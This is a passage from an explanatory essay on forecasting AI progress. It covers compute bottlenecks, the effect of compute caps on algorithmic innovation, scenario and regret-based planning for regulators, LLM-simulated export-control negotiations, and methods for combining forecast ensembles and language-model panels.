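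The assumption also rules out AI systems speeding up research enough to make up for scarce compute. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers makes algorithmic progress about 30 times faster with no additional compute. The example assumes that compute and research labor are complements, so neither can fully replace the other.

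*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close current AI systems are to accelerating progress without more people or compute. It measures capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. By its rough calculation, each one-point rise in the index has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if the gain per point reached about 15%. That gain has been rising, so it is safer to assume no self-sustaining acceleration in 2026 than in 2030.

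### The premises against later facts

Time horizons have recently grown faster than their long-run trend. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. AI Futures Project later estimated 4 to 4.5 months. The recent doubling times correspond to growth of roughly 6-fold to 17-fold a year. OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so the formula implies that its compute should now be growing that fast. Epoch AI's estimates of the growth in OpenAI's total compute in 2025 were only 3.2-fold and 4.5-fold. Growth in worldwide chip sales had meanwhile slowed to about 2.5-fold a year.

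The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's total includes compute for serving customers, and its research compute may have grown faster. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also notes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better training data is the more likely explanation. Reasoning models may also explain it. Epoch estimates that their arrival was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on some benchmarks. If that was a one-time gain, horizon growth could return to its older relationship with compute.

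OpenAI has also increased its planned spending since the projection was made. The increase would reduce the delay only if it makes compute grow faster after 2028. Doubling the planned spending in every year would raise compute, but its growth would still slow.

Faster horizon growth affects the delay more directly. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 35-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold. At the faster rate, models might manage month-long tasks before compute growth slows, in which case the slowdown would not delay that milestone.

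Nobody outside the companies can check the relationship properly for 2026, because developers haven't published training compute for their leading closed models. Recent growth is evidence against using the proportional rule over a year or two, and the seven-year delay is now a poor forecast of dates. This growth doesn't show that compute matters little, since horizons might have grown even faster with more compute. A compute slowdown lasting several years could still have roughly the effect that Whitfill and colleagues describe, if better algorithms do need more compute.

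### How much compute past innovations used

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied that condition by examining 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training. Each was used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and some were inherited from earlier versions of those models. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original research paper and added up the estimates. Where possible, Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips.

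Barnett found that about half of algorithmic innovations came from research that used no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and so would fit under a cap at that level. A limit of eight H100s per research group would also exclude only about half. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

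The method overstates how restrictive caps would be in some ways, because researchers with less compute could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier or use the same chips for longer. For example, eight H100s at 40% utilization can perform 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks. The method also understates the effect of caps in other ways, because published papers leave out most failed experiments, and later teams often run the large tests that show a technique still works at scale.

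Barnett's own data also suggest that a fixed cap would exclude more innovations over time. Among innovations that used significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. A cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's training compute, would have allowed 21 of the 36 innovations but none of the eight from 2024. Extrapolating to 2028, Barnett estimates a median of 10^24 FLOP for innovations that use significant compute.

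The hardware result is less certain because Barnett could find the chips' combined speed for only 23 innovations. Ten of the other 13 used more than 10^22 FLOP, so the missing cases are mostly large experiments.

The faster algorithms improve under a fixed compute cap, the sooner the cap loses its effect. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^22 FLOP after about six years at the slowest rate, but after less than two years at the fastest. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and eventually monitor much smaller computing clusters.

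### Small discoveries that matter at large scale

A technique can take little compute to discover but be valuable only in large models. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is one example. According to Barnett, its inventors used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP and trained each model on one machine with eight chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older architecture that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early form of the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

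They attributed another factor of 3.7 to a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain they reconstructed for 2012–2023. Most of the other changes they tested helped small and large models about equally but contributed little in total.

Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight, so we can't use it to estimate how much of this gain would remain under a cap. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed the discovery of the Transformer but not the Chinchilla research, which used about 10^23 FLOP. And developers limited to small training runs would have gotten only part of the Transformer's benefit.

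A cap could also prevent researchers from recognizing a good idea. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested techniques on two sizes of a small language model. The techniques they expected to depend on scale made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. A researcher who could run only the smaller test might have discarded them. But techniques that didn't depend on scale gave combined compute savings of up to 3.5-fold even in these small models, so some progress would continue under a strict cap.

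The evidence that most algorithmic gains depend on scale is still weak. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to more than 10,000 times as much compute. They also didn't test improvements in training data. Epoch AI thinks scale and better data both explain much of the measured progress. If data matters more, progress might depend less on large training runs, although companies often use large models to generate data for smaller ones.

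### Why the two papers point in different directions

Barnett asked which past discoveries would have fit under a fixed compute limit, and assumed that researchers used more compute than they needed. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that steady algorithmic progress requires continually growing compute. Barnett found that the compute researchers used grew 2.5-fold per year, which is consistent with that assumption, but they may have used more only because they had more.

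The papers also measure different outcomes. Barnett studied the discovery of algorithms, while Whitfill and colleagues forecast capability, which also depends directly on training compute. Caps could therefore slow capability growth considerably even if they left most algorithmic research intact. In the opening example, compute grows 5-fold and algorithmic progress is 3-fold. Halving compute growth on a logarithmic scale would then reduce combined growth by 30% if algorithms don't depend on compute, and by 50% under the proportional rule.

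*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of international agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Under that assumption, halving research compute would slow progress by 29%. This figure isn't comparable with the 30% above because it concerns the amount of compute rather than its growth rate.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labor can replace compute. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the existing data shaky and argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

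One useful experiment would give similar research teams the same amount of time but very different compute budgets, for example 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Each team would submit its best training method, and the organizers would test all of them in runs of 10^24 FLOP. If the methods from the smallest budgets did about as well as the others, Barnett's conclusion would look much stronger. If they did far worse, or worked well only in small models, that would support the assumption that better algorithms need more compute. At the 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar implied by Dean's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, each large test would cost about $2 million.

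Developers could also provide evidence without running new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, and their spending on experimental compute over time. Analysts could then check whether algorithmic progress slowed at companies whose experimental compute grew more slowly, after allowing for differences in staff and data.

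## Using scenarios when probabilities cannot be defended

Until someone runs such experiments, nobody can say with much confidence whether better algorithms require more compute. In the earlier example, halving compute growth slows progress by 50% if they do and by 30% if they don't. Reporting both results, with the assumption behind each, is more useful than reporting an average of 40%. Neither assumption leads to 40%, and that average depends on giving the two even odds, when another forecaster could defend very different odds with the same evidence.

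Scenarios also suit outcomes that depend on a few people's decisions, such as whether Beijing would approve H200 imports. A forecaster who couldn't defend a probability of approval could still have forecast imports with and without approval. When there is enough past data to estimate probabilities, as with next quarter's chip sales, a prediction interval is better because scenarios would discard what the data can tell us about likelihood.

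### Three kinds of scenario

An exploratory scenario follows assumptions to their consequences without claiming that they are likely, so it isn't wrong just because it didn't happen. We can test whether its assumptions are consistent with each other and with known limits. For example, Epoch AI's aggressive scenario for model counts barely passes this test because it would need so much power. Later, we can check whether any scenario in a set came close to what happened.

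A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition holds, such as an 80% chance that China imports at least 500,000 H200s in 2027 if Beijing approves them. If Beijing refuses, nobody can score the forecast.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may reveal little about a policy's effect. Governments might cap training runs only after a serious accident, and the accident might scare off investors. A forecast that progress will slow if governments adopt a cap could then be right even if the cap does nothing. Estimating the cap's effect requires comparing progress under the cap with what would have happened without it, given the same accident.

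A detailed narrative describes a single sequence of events, usually with dates. Readers can grade its claims one by one, but the complete story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

### Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a policy that does well enough in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best for the most likely one. In their 2003 RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it for policy questions that extend over decades. They proposed using a computer to search for plausible futures in which a strategy fails. The case for the strategy becomes stronger if the search finds none. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes testing strategies first and then identifying the scenarios that matter for policy.

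For a regulator that plans to review every model above a compute threshold, the procedure could look like this:

1. List the outside uncertainties, such as how fast total compute grows and what share of training compute the largest run takes.
2. List the policy options, such as how many reviews to prepare for.
3. Write down the causal relations that connect these to results. Here, the formula for the yearly number of new models above a threshold will do.
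4. Choose measures of success, such as few unreviewed models and little unused capacity.
5. Run the model for many combinations of uncertainties and options.
6. Find out what the failures have in common and whether another option avoids them.

The table shows step 5 for nine combinations. It gives the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, using the formula and Kumar and Manning's other central assumptions.

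| Largest run's share | 3-fold yearly growth in total compute | 4.1-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 112 | 132 |
| 16% | 62 | 82 | 94 |
| 30% | 41 | 52 | 58 |

A regulator with capacity for 100 reviews falls short in two of the nine cases, both with a share of 10%. With a share of 16%, growth would have to exceed about 5.5-fold a year to cause a shortfall. The regulator should therefore pay close attention to how developers divide compute among models. Two shortfalls in nine cases don't mean a 22% probability of a shortfall, because the count depends on which cases are included. Adding a row for a share of 5% would produce three more.

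A real analysis would run thousands of combinations and also vary the formula. All nine cases assume that developers don't respond to the rule, so they can't reveal a failure caused by such a response. Lempert and colleagues argue that a claim that holds in every scenario will hold in the actual future, but this is true only if at least one scenario is close to that future.

Advocates of these methods have proposed applying them to AI governance more broadly. They would build an agent-based model, in which simulated companies, regulators and users each follow their own rules, and have a computer search for policies that perform well on several goals. Such a model can represent developers' responses, but someone has to invent the rules behind those responses. With so little data, a small model makes it easier to see why a policy fails.

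### Choosing capacity by regret

An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss among the available options in the same scenario. Suppose the regulator can build capacity for 50, 100 or 150 reviews by the end of 2028. The scenarios are 45, 81 and 148 models, which are the low end, median and high end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^26 FLOP. This example assigns a loss of 1 to each unused review slot and 3 to each unreviewed model.

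If the regulator builds 100 places and 148 models arrive, 48 go unreviewed, at a cost of 144. With 150 places, only two would have been unused, at a cost of 2. The regret is 144 − 2 = 142. Repeating this calculation gives:

| Capacity | 45 models | 81 models | 148 models | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 74 | 292 | 292 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 142 | 142 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

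A regulator that wants to minimize its largest regret should build 150 places. The choice depends on how bad it is to miss a model:

| Cost of an unreviewed model | Largest regret with 50 places | With 100 | With 150 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 292 | 142 | 100 | 150 |

The choice changes from 100 to 150 places when the cost reaches about 2.1, so people who disagree about whether the true cost is 3 or 10 can still agree on 150 places.

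Probabilities can help at this stage, even rough ones. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. At a cost of 3 per unreviewed model, building 150 places instead of 100 saves 142 if 148 models arrive and costs an extra 50 in the other two scenarios. It has the lower average cost if the high scenario's probability p satisfies:

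142 × p > 50 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above 26%. A common method approximates a full forecast by its median and the ends of its 90% interval, and gives the high end a weight of about 18.5%. That is below 26%, so someone who trusts the forecast would build 100 places, while someone who thinks it misses many models that aren't notable could reasonably build 150.

Minimizing the largest regret still requires some judgment about probability, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. If the highest scenario were 120 models instead of 148, the largest regrets would be 180, 50 and 100, and the regulator would choose 100 places, the option whose largest regret is 50.

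The regulator may also be able to wait for more information. Lempert and colleagues favor adaptive strategies, which include plans to change course as evidence arrives. Suppose the regulator builds 100 places and can add 50 later for an extra cost of 20. The regrets are then 50, 0 and 20, so the largest regret is half the largest regret from building 150 places immediately. This works only if the regulator notices the growth in time. Public data are too incomplete for that, so developers would have to report their training runs.

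### AI 2027 and the effect of detail

*AI 2027* is a narrative in which AI systems take over AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe it as the most detailed public account of the view that scaling up current methods will soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

Detail makes a scenario easier to check. The compute figures in Dean's supplement were specific enough for others to find that some were too low, whereas a prediction of "rapid growth" would have been hard to fault. Writing down a sequence also forces an author to ask whether each event could happen in time for the next. For example, a sudden expansion of AI research needs data centers whose construction began a year or two earlier. Officials can also use scenarios to rehearse decisions. In exercises held in 2024, according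 to Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

The disadvantage of scenarios is that adding detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones did. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Adding another step can't raise that figure, but it may make the story easier to imagine, and people tend to judge events they can easily imagine as more likely. For example, "the US tightens chip exports after a cyberattack" may sound more likely than "the US tightens chip exports," although the second is true whenever the first is. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

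The scenario's main claim, that AI systems will come to do most AI research, could come true in many other ways, so the low probability of the whole story isn't a good objection to it. Accurate early predictions, such as those about chips, are only weak evidence that AI systems will take over research.

Readers can protect themselves by estimating the probability of the main outcome before reading the story, or by writing an equally detailed story that ends differently. They should also check whether the authors have since changed their view. Sarma and colleagues note that by late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his estimate from about 2027, the year in the title, to about 2030.

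### Gaps in validation

Sarma and colleagues' April 2026 review covers AGI forecasts made with surveys, prediction markets, compute models and scenarios. A basic problem is that single teams or individuals build most of the influential forecasting models, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test alternative assumptions. The benchmarks used to track progress often stop distinguishing between leading AI models within two years.

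Survey results depend heavily on wording. In one large survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The review also cites an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

Forecasts can change what they predict, which makes them harder to evaluate. Chip companies used Moore's law as a shared target, which helped make it come true. If investors build data centers because they believe a compute forecast, the forecast's accuracy is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood what drives growth.

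Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute trends, capital investment and the general shift toward earlier AGI dates as "high," and that of specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as "low." The ratings reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. The high rating for compute is reasonable for the direction of the trend but not for its exact rate, because the estimated growth of chip sales depends heavily on the period used to fit the trend.

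The shift toward earlier dates probably doesn't deserve a high rating. The review treats surveys, markets and models as independent methods, but it also says that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

The review advises planners to ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment policy. But it isn't a systematic review, and it largely assumes that investment and progress will continue. It mentions a long stagnation but doesn't develop that scenario. Planners should develop it, because a regulator that hires enough staff for 150 reviews would have many idle staff if investment collapsed.

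### Simulating export-control negotiations

Language models can also generate scenarios by playing the parts of governments and companies. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulated negotiations over the 2022 US chip export controls. AI agents played 13 roles, including the US and Chinese governments, Nvidia and TSMC. Each agent received a description of its role's goals and past behavior, based on public records. The simulation used two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

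The agents first spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another. They changed position in only 1 of 370 opportunities with DeepSeek-V3 and 13 of 390 with Qwen. Le and colleagues then let the agents propose joint projects, such as chip factories and investment funds. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none with both American and Chinese participants. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had participants from both countries. The deals included a jointly verified class of weaker chips that China could buy.

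The large effect of one instruction shows how much the result depends on the setup, and Le and colleagues call the contrast a property of the instruction. The result therefore doesn't establish that the US and China won't cooperate unless something forces them to. The models were also trained on text written after 2022, so they may have reproduced the rivalry described in it. In a separate check on other models, an older OpenAI model recalled four of six test facts about later outcomes, and a 2025 Claude model recalled all six.

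More runs wouldn't solve these problems. Suppose a model overestimates the chance of Chinese retaliation by 20 percentage points because of its training, and each run adds a random error of about 10 points. Averaging 100 runs reduces the random error to about 1 point but leaves the 20-point error unchanged. The average is a precise estimate of how this model plays China with these instructions, but the runs aren't independent observations of the Chinese government. The 13 agents aren't independent of each other either, because the same model plays all of them in a given run.

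Using a different model for each government would also be a problem, because a stronger model playing the US might get it a better deal for reasons unrelated to its real bargaining power. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, cites an experiment at Anthropic in which agents traded employees' belongings. The more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of AI agents in trade negotiations, states that it isn't meant to predict real events or guide policy.

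Agreement between a simulation and a published scenario can also be misleading. Le and colleagues used *AI 2027* as a minor source for their agents' descriptions, so if their simulated governments behaved as governments do in *AI 2027*, that would provide little support for either the simulation or the scenario.

In a wider test, Le and colleagues had models predict whether AI policies would help or harm each affected group. A single request covering all groups scored 0.77 out of 1. Separate agents for each group scored 0.65, and letting them communicate for three rounds raised their score to only 0.70. An analyst who wants a forecast should therefore start with the single request, and use the agents to suggest deals or responses missing from a set of exploratory scenarios.

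Predictions recorded before the outcome provide a better test, because no model can have had access to the result. Le and colleagues have saved 68 predictions about whether pending measures will pass, and plan to check them after the current US Congress ends in January 2027. The results will show how well the system predicts legislation, but not how well its agents imitate Beijing.

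## Combining models into an ensemble

An average of several forecasts is often more accurate than most of them, because their errors partly cancel when some are too high and others too low. But an ensemble captures only the uncertainty in the ways its models differ, so the first thing to check is how they differ.

| What varies | Example | Uncertainty it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024: 384,000 H100-equivalents by the power method, 506,000 by the spending method | Not knowing the present values |
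| Parameter values | Kumar and Manning's 1,000 repetitions, each with its own random draws | Parameter uncertainty |
| Equations | The forecasts of 125-fold, 46-fold and 27-fold growth over three years | Structural uncertainty |
| Forecasters | Two teams answering the same question | Differences in judgment, usually mixed with all of the above |

Kumar and Manning's 1,000 repetitions all use the same equations, so they are not an ensemble of different models, and their 90% intervals cover only uncertainty in the parameters. If model sizes stop following the pattern of 2017–2023, all 1,000 results will be wrong for the same reason.

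### Variance within members and between them

When each member is a full probability distribution, the variance of the whole ensemble has two parts. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, give the formula:

total variance = Σ wᵢ σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight of member i, σᵢ² is its variance, μᵢ is its mean and μ is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the average variance within members, and the second is the variance between their means.

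The two lines fitted earlier to chip sales make an ensemble. For the third quarter of 2029, the line fitted to the longer window predicted 1.2 billion H100-equivalents, and the line fitted to the shorter window predicted 220 million. On a natural logarithmic scale, their 90% intervals correspond to standard deviations of about 0.42 and 0.31. With equal weights, the variance within members is therefore (0.42² + 0.31²) / 2 = 0.14. Each mean is 0.85 from their midpoint, so the variance between members is 0.85² = 0.72.

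Disagreement between the two lines therefore accounts for 84% of the total variance. Measuring past sales more precisely would barely narrow the forecast, whereas evidence about which window is right could narrow it a lot.

### Three ways to average two growth rates

Kumar and Manning had two estimates of how fast the compute used for AI grows. Dean's forecast gave 3.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 gave 6.3-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight because of the detailed analysis behind it, and called the weighting subjective. The same rates and weights can produce very different forecasts for four years ahead:

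| Method | Equivalent yearly growth | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Average the rates, then compound | 4.1-fold | 290-fold |
| Average the logarithms of the rates, then compound | 4.0-fold | 248-fold |
| Compound each rate, then average the outcomes | 4.7-fold | 494-fold |

The 494-fold figure is the expected growth if one of the two rates holds for all four years, with a 75% chance that it is the slower one. Four years at 3.4-fold per year give 134-fold growth, and four years at 6.3-fold per year give 1,575-fold. The faster rate contributes 80% of the average despite having a quarter of the weight. This average is right for estimating an expected cost that is proportional to compute, but it poorly describes the growth at either rate.

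The figure of 290 is the expected growth if the rate is drawn at random again each year, with the same 75% and 25% odds. This assumes that one year's growth rate doesn't help predict the next year's, which is hard to defend when data centers take years to build.

Three years of 3.4-fold growth and one year of 6.3-fold growth, in any order, would produce the 248. It is also the best single forecast for minimizing the average squared error on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of twice the true value is as bad as a forecast of half the true value. A forecaster who wants the most likely outcome, and believes that one rate will persist, would instead choose 134.

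The largest average is twice the smallest, so if a forecaster reports only "a weighted average of two growth rates", readers can't reproduce the result or tell which question the forecaster was answering.

Kumar and Manning took a weighted average of the two rates and then added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate of 6.3 is more than four standard deviations above their average of 4.1, so their simulations almost never include it, although they gave it a quarter of the weight. Choosing one of the two rates at random for each simulation, using the same weights, would have kept the disagreement between the rates and given a standard deviation of about 1.3.

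Kumar and Manning's counts of models above a threshold are less sensitive to the choice of weights than total compute is. When they raised the historical rate's weight from 10% to 50%, the median number of models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028 rose from 150 to 195. But no choice of weights can correct for the two rates measuring different things. Dean's rate is for one leading developer's compute, while the historical rate is for the training of notable models. Kumar and Manning extended the historical rate to all AI work by assuming that training's share of compute stayed constant.

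### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Two common ways to combine full distributions are to average their probabilities or to average their quantiles. In the first, called a linear pool, the ensemble's probability of a result below any given value is the average of the members' probabilities. In the second, the ensemble's 5th percentile is the average of the members' 5th percentiles, and likewise for every other percentile.

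The two lines for chip sales show how much this matters. With equal weights, and averaging on a logarithmic scale, the results for the third quarter of 2029 are:

| | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Longer window | 600 million | 2.4 billion |
| Shorter window | 130 million | 360 million |
| Average of probabilities | 150 million | 2.1 billion |
| Average of quantiles | 280 million | 930 million |

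The top of the first combined interval is 14 times the bottom, compared with 3.3 times for the second. Averaging quantiles also puts about half of the probability between 360 and 600 million, where each line puts only about 5%. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the same difference with two normal distributions. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two peaks, whereas averaging their quantiles always gives a single peak.

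*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing between the methods according to what the models' disagreement represents, at least when there are no outcomes to test them on. Averaging quantiles treats the members as noisy versions of one correct distribution and cancels out their differences, which suits two analysts' estimates of Nvidia's prices from the same accounts. Averaging probabilities treats the members as alternative descriptions of the future and keeps their differences. A forecaster should therefore average the probabilities of two lines that differ on whether the growth of 2023 will return.

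According to *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), averaging probabilities makes the combined interval too wide if each model's intervals already contain the truth as often as they should. But if the models are overconfident, averaging quantiles can leave the combined interval too narrow. Shandross and colleagues report that COVID-19 models were more overconfident about the longer term, and that the best method there was a trimmed linear pool, which leaves out the most extreme probabilities before averaging. Compute forecasts for several years ahead are probably overconfident too, since their intervals usually leave out structural uncertainty, and this is another reason to prefer averaging probabilities.

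### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, a simple average of the members' forecasts often does better than an average that gives more weight to the members with the smallest past errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes this as the "forecast combination puzzle," a name Stock and Watson introduced in 2004. The main explanation is that the forecaster has to estimate the unequal weights, which adds an error that equal weights don't have.

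For example, suppose two forecasts have independent errors, with variances of 1 for A and 1.5 for B. The best weights are 60% for A and 40% for B, which give a combined error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, which is 4% worse. If the forecaster instead has to estimate the variances from five past outcomes, and the errors are normally distributed, the estimated weight for A will fall between 23% and 88% nine times out of ten. At 88% the error variance is 33% above the best possible, and at 23% it is 57% above.

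*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts a similar explanation that Smith and Wallis gave in 2009, that assuming equal weights can work better than estimating them when the best weights are nearly equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights are often further from the best ones than equal weights are. It's also hard to tell from past outcomes whether one set of weights is better than another. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets must differ by a surprising amount before their accuracy differs meaningfully.

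Fitted weights can beat equal weights even with little data if one member of the ensemble is clearly better. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combined a seasonal and a subseasonal forecast to predict the first hard freeze of the season. Only 19 past cases were available for fitting, but most of the fitted combinations beat equal weights because the seasonal forecast was much more accurate than the subseasonal one.

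Compute forecasters rarely have even 19 independent outcomes, so they should start with equal weights and depart from them only for a reason they could have written down in advance, such as a forecast that would require more electricity than anyone expects to be available. Equal weights give too much combined weight to models that are near copies of each other. If two of three forecasts use Dean's growth rate, that rate gets two thirds of the weight.

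### Finding hidden dependence

To find such copies, a forecaster can list the inputs of every member and mark the ones that appear more than once. Several of the forecasts and estimates covered so far have inputs in common:

| Shared input | Used in |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database of notable models | Kumar and Manning's model counts and Epoch AI's own |
| Dean's growth rate and division of compute between training and other uses | *AI 2027* and Kumar and Manning's model counts |
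| Epoch AI's chip counts | Epoch AI's estimates of the world's compute and ChinaTalk's estimate of China's |
| CNAS's work on smuggling | Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's smuggling estimates |

Published descriptions of models don't always mention every input. Where the models are available to run, a forecaster can find which ones share an input by changing it and rerunning them all. For example, if the forecaster changes Epoch's estimate for Google's chips, the models whose forecasts change depend on that estimate.

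Once there are outcomes, the forecaster can measure how strongly the members' errors correlate. Correlation between the forecasts themselves isn't enough, because accurate forecasts agree with each other even if they are independent. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, and all N members are equally accurate, the number of independent members that would do as well is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

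Five forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasts. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.4.

Forecasters of COVID-19 cases in the US had enough outcomes to measure how well their ensemble performed. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the ensemble improved on a simple baseline by 34%. The improvement would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. The models' errors were highly correlated, and most of the models were probably also biased.

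Nobody can estimate ρ well for compute forecasts yet. A practical alternative is to group forecasts that share their main input, divide the weight equally among groups, and then divide each group's weight among its members. Choosing the groups requires judgment because forecasts can overlap partially. For example, the two forecasts of model counts share a database but use different equations, so together they count as more than one forecast but less than two.

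### Panels of language models

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models, which makes it easy to assemble a large panel, though it is hard to find models that are independent of one another.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 50 experts with 40 different roles between them, such as economist or policy analyst. The experts gave probabilities for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least between rounds, so an expert that repeated a wrong answer counted for more than one that corrected itself.

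*An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) used the same model for the panelists and the organizer. It gave each panelist a randomly chosen nationality, education and career, but only through the prompt. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also used language models as panelists and mediator.

Giving copies of a model different roles changes what they emphasize, but they have all learned from the same text. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much this matters when 15 open models estimated quantities from incomplete information, a task similar to estimating a company's compute. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas averaging 30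 independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement but left the shared error almost unchanged.

Using different models helps somewhat. In the same tests, 30 answers from different models counted as 1.65. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similarly accurate models in a team reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models were fairly small, so the exact figures may not hold for leading ones.

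Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Shared training data may be one cause, but some of the correlation comes from the questions. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from different sources. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found on 113 such questions that the best combinations use models that are accurate and weakly correlated, so it is still worth choosing models carefully.

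Barrett and colleagues reported that their panel was better calibrated than Metaculus on 100 questions, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events actually happened. That may justify including such a panel in an ensemble, but the panel should count as one member no matter how many roles it contains.

### Why a few scenarios are not a sample

Averaging scenarios can look like averaging the members of an ensemble. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) projected the electricity use of six large companies' data centers. They chose growth rates of 15%, 25% and 35% a year for new AI sites, and plotted the mean and range of the three scenarios. Total use rises from about 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 239 and 295 in 2030.

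A sample is informative about a population because common values are more likely to be drawn than rare ones. Chen and colleagues chose their three growth rates rather than sampling them, so the average of 25% reflects their choice. Adding a scenario with 55% growth would raise the average to 32.5%. Replacing the three rates with 5%, 25% and 45% would keep the average at 25% but double the standard deviation, without any new evidence about the future.

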